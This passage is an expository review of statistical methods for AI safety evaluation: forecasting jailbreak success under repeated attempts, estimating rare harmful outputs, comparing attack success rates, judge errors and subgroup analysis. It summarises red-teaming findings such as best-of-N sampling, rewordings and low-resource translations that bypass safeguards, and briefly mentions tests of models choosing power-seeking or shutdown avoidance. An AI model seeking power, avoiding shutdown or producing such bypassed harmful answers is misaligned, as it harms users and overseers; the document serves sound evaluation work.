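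The individual curves are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers usually estimate a prompt's whole curve from its number of successes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that, with this method, the estimate at one number of attempts determines the estimates at all the others. The estimated curve is therefore nearly exponential even if the attempts were not independent. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already fitted similar average curves with two models, one in which difficulty varies and one in which attempts become less independent as they accumulate. Both fitted well, so the average curve isn't enough to tell which is right. Independence is a safe assumption when someone resamples a fixed prompt with nothing carried over, but not when an attacker learns from each refusal.

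Levi's fits with varying problem difficulty gave an exponent of about 0.35 for mathematics and coding tasks, so halving the share of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues point out that with any exponent below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even if the model would eventually solve every problem.

The exponent depends on the test set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear partly because designers give benchmarks a wide spread of difficulty. The power law cannot continue indefinitely on a finite set. With 159 prompts, the average failure rate eventually falls only as fast as that of the hardest prompt that can succeed. If some prompts can never succeed, the average levels off above zero, which is why Levi includes a ceiling on the success rate.

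### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

An evaluator who can run only 100 attempts per prompt may want to estimate the chance of at least one success in 1,000. The obvious method is to estimate each prompt's success rate p from the 100 attempts, calculate 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with k = 1,000, and average the results across prompts. This estimate tends to be too low because it treats every prompt with no successes as completely safe. A prompt with a success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

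Another common method fits a straight line to the average curve on logarithmic scales and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues show that this extrapolation can predict success rates above 100%. The method also treats points on the curve as independent observations, although they come from the same attempts and differ in precision.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of success rates. They can't measure the exact rate of a prompt with no successes, but they can count such prompts and choose a distribution that puts the right share of them in the range too low to measure. On simulated data, this method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later found that a version of the method consistently underestimated success rates at large numbers of attempts.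 They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, fitted directly to the counts of successes. This model assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also gave more attempts to the prompts with the fewest successes, because more attempts at a prompt that succeeds half the time give little information about the hard ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same kind of model for jailbreaks. If A(n) is the share of prompts with at least one success in n attempts, they predict the share for a larger number N as

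A(N) = 1 − [1 − A(n)] (n/N)ᵇ,

with b taken from the fitted distribution. If 60% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and b is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

They tested three attack methods on two models with two judges, using 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench prompts to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, the true figure was 92.6%, while their method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%. However, nine of their twelve forecasts were too low, by up to 6 points, and underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety.

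These forecasts extrapolate to ten times as many attempts on prompts the researchers already have. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below about one in 10,000, because their data contained only 10,000 attempts per prompt. They note that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts. Both papers also assume that every attempt at a prompt has the same chance of success, which excludes attackers who adapt.

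### Forecasting the effect of more prompts

A deployed model also receives prompts that no evaluator has tried. In principle, the chance of at least one failure on fresh prompts depends only on the average failure rate, but a small test set may miss the prompts that contribute most to that average. Suppose the model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet 100,000 prompts after release will almost certainly produce at least one failure.

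Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any occur. They start from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have an elicitation probability of 0.001 even if every answer seen so far was safe. They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts:

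- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one unwanted answer if the model answers each prompt once

All three depend on how elicitation probabilities behave at the top end. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The score at the top 1/n of the distribution should then rise linearly with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

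This means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Multiplying by it again for each further tenfold increase in n gives the later rows.

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
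|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test set |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test set |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

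The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were better, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the simpler method.

In a second set of experiments, models with different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-query risk was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The paper acknowledges that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would do in an open-ended task.

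All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail if users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. The forecasts also rest on only ten prompts from each test set, and Jones and colleagues checked them on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. A company with billions of prompts a day would have to extrapolate much further.

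### Measuring small probabilities

In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than measuring the chance of a harmful answer directly. The calculation takes a single run of the model but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment they sampled answers, and the worst-query forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But sampling took a lot of compute, and they excluded substances for which at least one prompt already elicited the information at least half the time.

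Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered version will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is about (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or the correct one in 10,000. An evaluator who drew 500 samples from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

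In the paper's tests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

They then used the method to measure how much wording matters. A language model rephrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the riskiest of the 25 versions. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence of a low failure rate on other wordings of the same request. The contrast between the two 1% models also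 depends on what counts as a prompt, since a model that never fails on one wording of a request may fail regularly on another.

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from new prompts using the distribution of the failure probabilities they estimated for individual prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They fitted F on 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the rest well. This was an easier test than deployment, because the random split put versions of the same request in both the fitting and test sets.

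Forecasts of tiny probabilities also need a suitable scoring rule. An error measured in orders of magnitude is infinite if the forecast is exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule that stays finite in that case and lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more than overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that extreme-value forecasts of its worst risks become more accurate.

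### Comparing attack success rates

Published attack success rates often hide these differences in counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the study generated 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to choose which one to judge. For the older method, the study judged a single response to each prompt. If every response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which method is more effective.

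The same name can refer to several quantities.

| Counting rule | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| One response per prompt | The chance that a single response is harmful |
| Any of K responses | The chance of at least one harmful response in K tries |
| Any of several attack variants | The chance that at least one variant works on a given prompt |
| Best variant, tested on new prompts | The success rate of one variant chosen in advance |
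| Best variant, chosen on the test prompts | The highest success rate among the variants on those prompts |

Suppose one variant works on 30 of 100 prompts and another works on 25 of the others. The success rate is 55% if a success by either variant counts, but 30% for the better variant alone. Choosing the best variant on the test prompts also inflates its score. If 20 variants each have a true success rate of 30% and their results are independent, the best of them will score about 39% on 100 prompts by luck. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label "Top-1" refers to different rules in different papers.

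They also repeated part of the disputed study with Llama 2 models, using 49 settings for how randomly the model samples its answers. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose as sampling became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Many other prompts became less likely to succeed, which kept the single-response average steady.

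A fair baseline needs as many tries as the attack. Another study compared 17 attack methods, giving the attacks about 50 tries but the baseline only one response to each unmodified prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified prompt, at a more random setting, 83% of prompts succeeded. They used a different judge, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 88%, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60%.

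Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison valid. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing one response with the best of 392 fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. To check for coherence, researchers have to state what counts as success, which mix of harmful goals they mean to cover, and what resources the attacker has.

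The second condition, measurement validity, is that the reported rates accurately estimate those quantities. It can fail if the prompts don't clearly request prohibited content. The study of 17 methods reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts about political activities. These prompts were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed all ten and found that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

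It can also fail because of the judge. If a is the true success rate, the expected reported rate for one response per prompt is

(true positive rate) × a + (false positive rate) × (1 − a).

Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model's responses, the judge detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second model's responses, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. Judge errors can also reverse a ranking. In one published comparison, a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

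Even a coherent comparison with a perfect judge may hold only for a particular number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the 15th. A curve of success rates over a range of attempts would show this reversal.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define the quantity they want to measure before testing, check that complying with each prompt would be harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method. Researchers can correct statistically for known judge errors, but they often can't repair a mismatch in counting rules later, because that requires a record of every attempt.

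## Choosing a summary for a safety claim

Evaluators should choose which figure to report based on what they want to claim. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of all requests but to 20% of requests in one language. The 1% figure correctly predicts the total number of harmful answers, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to offer the model to speakers of that language. The table lists five common claims, each with a suitable summary and a case where that summary fails.

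| Claim | Suitable summary | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment will cause little harm | Mean probability of failure under the target mix, weighted by severity | The test set leaves out requests that are common after release |
| No group is badly served | Failure rate of the worst-served group | Small groups look bad by chance |
| No failure is common | Upper confidence bound on the failure rate, or a high quantile of the per-prompt rates | Many test prompts are near-copies of each other |
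| A change harms no identifiable class of prompts or users | Effect in each class | The evaluator searched many classes, or effects cancel within a class |
| One model is safer than another | Paired difference on the same prompts | The judge is stricter with one of the models |

### Expected harm

To predict harm after release, an evaluator estimates

H = Σᵥ qᵥ Σₖ sₖpᵥₖ,

where qᵥ is the share of real requests in group v, pᵥₖ is the probability of failure type k on such a request, and sₖ is the severity of that failure. This is standardization with severity weights added.

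The severity weights can determine the sign of an effect. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of mild failures from 2% to 1% but raises the rate of severe ones from 0.001% to 0.003%. The filter reduces expected harm only if a severe failure is less than 500 times as bad as a mild one. An unweighted failure rate would show a large improvement either way.

The estimate also depends on having the right mix of requests. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless we assume something about how the test requests relate to those in deployment. For example, a model that fails only on requests in Swahili will pass an English-only test of any size.

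Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

### The worst-served group

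Some groups are served much worse than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they bypassed a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. An average over all languages, weighted by traffic, could easily hide such a gap.

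But the observed gap between the best and worst groups will usually be above zero even when a system serves all groups equally well. If the true error rate is 10% in each of ten language varieties and an evaluator tests 100 cases in each, the best and worst observed rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases in each, the average gap is still 4.6 points.

The worst-group rate can also mislead if it counts only one kind of error. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that reporting only false alarms can make the language a system handles worst look the most fairly treated. A filter that recognises nothing in a language flags no messages in it, so it raises no false alarms but misses every harmful message.

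Comparing many versions of a system adds another bias. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied software that rewrites a model's instructions to improve its accuracy. On one task, detecting toxic comments that mention any of eight identity groups, the best of 36 instructions raised accuracy in the worst group by 1.9 points. But picking the best of 36 would give an average gain of 2.7 points even if none were better than the original. The researchers estimated this chance gain by resampling the test examples, subtracting each instruction's observed gain, and recording the largest gain that remained.

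The worst-group rate can also hide an improvement. In a test of six languages, one instruction raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German accuracy fell by an amount within the noise, and German became the new worst language, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Worst-group accuracy can never rise by more than the accuracy of the group that started lowest, so Marchenko and Somov report that group separately. As with prompts that look harmed, choosing the group on one set of data and measuring its gain on another is safer.

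Four instructions significantly improved results for the group that initially did worst on Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and two of the instructions significantly lowered accuracy on at least one of them. A worst-group gain is therefore evidence of an instruction's effect only on the model tested.

### The price of detail

After n independent prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a result, falls to 5%. It equals

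1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small rates, this is close to 3/n, an approximation known in medicine as the rule of three. The table shows what we can conclude from 300 prompts without a failure if they come from 30 equally common classes, with ten prompts from each.

| Claim | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average rate over all classes | 0.99% |
| Rate in one class chosen in advance | 25.9% |
| Rate in every class at once | 47.3% |

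The last row is higher because 30 separate bounds have 30 chances to be wrong, so each needs a stricter confidence level. The first two rows are consistent because if one class failed 25.9% of the time and the others never did, the average would be 0.86%. An evaluator needs 299 prompts per class, or 8,970 in total, to bound each class's failure rate below 1%. For all 30 bounds to hold at once, the evaluator needs 637 per class, or 19,110 in total.

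*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* calculates a similar loss of precision for comparing two models while data are still coming in. If the evaluator keeps a separate interval for each of J equally common classes and combines them to estimate the average difference, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the interval from pooled data, or about 5.5 times as wide for 30 classes. Reaching a conclusion then takes roughly J times as many tests. The paper recommends pooling when only one target mix of classes matters and it is fixed in advance, and separate intervals when people need results for each class or may change the mix later.

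All these bounds assume the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that handles one version well usually handles the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If the 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 templates and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent prompts, and the bound on the average rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all versions of a template give the same result, they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and gives each group equal weight, so that uncertainty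 depends on the number of topics.

An evaluator whose test has found some kinds of failure may also want to know how common an unseen kind could be. After 300 prompts, the 1% bound applies to any one kind named in advance, but many kinds may be unseen, and the evaluator needs a bound on the most common of them. At most 1/p mutually exclusive kinds can each have probability p or more, and each goes unseen with probability at most (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting the product to 5% gives a bound of about 2.2%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops intervals for this problem, which also arises in drug safety and engineering.

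"No failure is common" can also mean that few prompts fail often when users repeat them. The right summary for this claim is a high quantile of the per-prompt failure rates. If an evaluator measures these rates accurately on 299 randomly drawn prompts, the highest measured rate is, with 95% confidence, at least the 99th percentile of the rates across all prompts. Extreme-value forecasts extrapolate beyond the tested prompts, which requires further assumptions.

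### What a clean red-team result proves

Kaur argues that critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected, because one can calculate which claims a benchmark supports. The paper measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a worrying failure rate p divided by its probability at half that rate. For n prompts without a failure, this is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

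If the worrying failure rate is 1%, seeing no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. In both cases the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174, assuming independent prompts.

The next table shows how many prompts each of two standards requires. The first is that a model with the worrying failure rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. The second is that a test with no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of ten.

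| Worrying rate | Prompts for under 5% false passes | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Existing benchmarks can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. A clean result at that size can't shift the odds by a factor of two if the worrying failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For catastrophic failures that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

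According to the paper, a clean result can also be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when the worrying rate is above 0.13%. But a worrying rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, so even one failure is evidence for the lower rate, and both results favour safety.

The same calculation applies to experts who adapt their attacks as they go, but the unit is the whole campaign. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If it would also break an acceptable model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a red-team exercise informative. To estimate that rate,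 evaluators have to run the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says companies rarely report this.

Kaur then examined eight test suites, assuming in each case that one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%. The chance of detecting this difference ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. An 80% chance of detecting it would require 3,679 prompts per model if the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same prompts and the safer one fails only where the other does, about a third as many would be enough. Because the failure rates are assumed and the suites don't all measure harm, the detection chances don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest, for example, includes safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much.

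Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. Only one harm rate in them came with exact counts of both failures and tests, and no document described how the results depended on each other. For example, Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 says that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company sampled five responses per prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

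### Effects by class and the danger of searching

When developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them, the average effect can hide different effects on different groups. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), one method that used 3-bit numbers to store parameters raised a model's preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points for the male group and lowered it by about 4 for the female group, while the overall change was close to zero. Reporting results by group reveals this difference, but effects can still cancel within a group, so it helps to also report the share of prompts where the effect was in the wrong direction.

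Subgroup analyses can also suggest harm that isn't there. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. The analysts divided the patients by astrological sign to show how unreliable subgroup results are.

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
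| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under two of the twelve astrological signs. If the true effect is the same for everyone and the signs are equally common, each sign has about a 7% chance of showing no benefit. The chance that at least one sign shows no benefit is about 56%, so an analyst who looks for one will find it more often than not, even for a drug that clearly works.

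Subgroup analyses also miss real differences, because each group contains few deaths. Peto suggests three partial remedies:

- name one subgroup in advance, with a prediction of how its result will differ
- apply the overall proportional effect to each subgroup and give little weight to the subgroup's own result
- look at a related outcome that is more common than death, such as a cancer's return, where differences between groups are easier to measure

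All three work for language models, and graded severity or logit differences could replace the third. Evaluators can also write new prompts for the class that looked harmed and test it again.

The second remedy assumes that the proportional effect is similar in every group. That is plausible for star signs but less so for languages, because a filter may work well in English and not at all in Amharic.

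### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting each group's own result and giving every group the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses this formula for group a:

estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σₐ²)] × (Zₐ − μ).

Here Zₐ is the group's observed result, μ is the mean over groups, σₐ is the standard deviation of the sampling noise, and τ is the standard deviation of the real differences between groups. The noisier a group's result, the more the formula pulls it towards the mean.

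Suppose the mean failure rate is 10%, τ is 2 points and one language has an observed rate of 16%. With 100 prompts, σₐ is about 3 points, so the estimate keeps 31% of the language's distance from the mean and comes to 11.8%. With 1,000 prompts, it keeps 82% and comes to 14.9%.

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) see partial pooling as an answer to the problem of testing many groups. The usual corrections widen each estimate's interval without moving the estimate. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer look extreme by chance, and makes them more precise. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) adapt partial-pooling models to AI evaluations, where prompts belong to tasks and tasks to wider domains.

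The formula assumes that the groups' true rates come from one normal distribution, and that nothing known in advance distinguishes one group from another. This assumption fails in the case that matters most for safety, when one group is much worse than the rest. Suppose the model's failure rate is 2% on 29 classes of prompts and 20% on one other, with ten prompts tested in each. If the model fails on two of the ten prompts in that class, as expected, the pooled estimate for the class is only about 8%. Pooling improves the estimates on average, but it understates the dangerous class's failure rate by more than half. An evaluator who has reason to expect a high failure rate in a class should model that class separately.

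Pooling also doesn't solve the problem for the 30 classes with no failures. Their results are all the same, so the formula would estimate τ as zero and treat the classes as identical. A fuller model would put each class's bound between 1% and 26%, depending largely on how much variation between classes was assumed before the test.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a careful study of AI misuse risk, reports an overall result, effects for each task and a partially pooled estimate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using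 harmless materials. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
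| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main result is based on nine successes, five in the internet group, which had no language models, and four in the group that had them. This is no evidence that the models helped, but it is compatible with their having raised the success rate by a factor of 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. They calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

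At the task level, by contrast, success is higher in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences is significant. The largest effect is in cell culture when measured by risk difference, but in RNA measurement when measured by risk ratio.

Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, the improvement in cell culture was significant (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of outcomes, because each task tests a different skill. Multiplying the p-value by four, the number of secondary outcomes, would give 0.10. Attendance may also have depended on how well the work was going, so randomization doesn't fully protect this comparison from bias.

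After seeing the low success rates, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model that partially pools the effect across the five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' skill. It gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

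These figures are compatible with the main result, which concerns finishing a whole sequence, because the 1.42 concerns success at a typical step. The 1.42 also depends on treating the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of similar tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate reliably how much the effect varies, and a real project might depend on one step where the effect is unusual. In cloning, for example, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents.

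Measuring progress within tasks gave stronger evidence that the language models helped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the comparison group reached the step. The probability that the models helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. Reaching a late step requires passing the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent.

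Tests for cell culture found no sign that the effect depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or language models. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that no group of novices gets more help. A claim about expected harm would also need the number of people likely to try and their success rate without AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because the study tested novices with models from mid-2025, which are now long out of date.

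### Paired differences and the judge

Running two systems on the same prompts removes differences in the prompt mix but not errors in scoring. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested an instruction to list the available and missing evidence before answering a clinical question, and to avoid a firm diagnosis if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 questions with a standard prompt and with the new instruction. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident. In a separate test, Afrasyab measured how often the models gave the right diagnosis in cases with enough information for one.

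| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, new instruction | Reduction in points | Change in correct diagnoses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | −10 |
| All | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 | −30 |

The average reduction of 24.7 points has a 95% interval from 21.8 to 27.7. Of the 1,200 pairs of answers, 348 went from unsafe to safe and 52 went from safe to unsafe, though some of the 52 may be noise because the main comparison used one answer per condition. A statistical test gave strong evidence that the instruction's effect differed between models. Afrasyab also tested the overall effect and twelve subgroups, using a stricter threshold for significance to account for the number of tests. The reduction remained significant in all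 of them except cases with complete information, where there was least for the instruction to change.

The odds ratio depends on what one adjusts for. The raw percentages give 0.34, while a statistical model that adjusts for language model, dataset and question type gives 0.22. The likely cause is non-collapsibility rather than confounding, because both conditions contain the same questions.

The average loss of 30 points in correct diagnoses does not match the loss for any of the four models. A simple average of their losses would be about 19 points. For the average to reach 30, between 42% and 50% of the cases must have come from Gemini. A hospital that adopted the instruction would lose almost no correct diagnoses if it used GPT-5.5, but most of them if it used Gemini.

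The size of the safety gain also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs, the reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges scored, 1,147 were called unsafe only by GPT-5.4-nano and 15 only by Claude Sonnet 5. Two doctors reviewed a sample of these disagreements and sided with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could judge.

The judges differed by 54 points on Gemini's answers and 5 on Grok's. Using only the first judge would therefore exaggerate the difference between the models in a paired comparison, even though both answered the same questions.

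Judge errors may also differ between the two prompts. In a sample reviewed by three doctors, the first judge caught all six unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones. With the same error rates in the main test, it would have flagged at least 45% of answers under either prompt, but it flagged only 24.7% under the new instruction. Either the reviewed sample was unrepresentative, which Afrasyab considers possible, or the judge wrongly flags fewer safe answers when they follow the new instruction. In the second case, part of the 24.7-point gain comes from the change in wrong flags.

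The instruction still seems to change behaviour. When Afrasyab kept the instruction's headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the judge flagged 79.8% of answers, compared with 22.9% for the full instruction on the same questions. The judge was therefore not simply rewarding the headings. Afrasyab concludes that scores from such judges support claims about the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

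### The case for a single average

Some decisions depend only on the total effect. If a developer must either switch a filter on for everyone or leave it off, and harms to different people can be added up, the better choice is the one with less expected harm. If the average weights each class correctly, the effects by class can't change that choice. They matter if the developer can treat classes differently, or considers it wrong to offset harm to one group against benefits to another.

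Even when a developer can make a separate decision for each class, noisy estimates can make the results worse than a single decision based on the average. Suppose a filter lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8% in each of 30 classes, and the developer tests 200 prompts per class with the filter and another 200 without it. The average reduction will be nearly four standard errors from zero, but in any one class the filter has about a 24% chance of appearing to do harm. A developer who switched it off wherever it looked harmful would switch it off in about seven classes and lose almost a quarter of the benefit. Peto complains that the same thing happens in medicine, where doctors and regulators deny patients effective treatments because of chance results in subgroups.

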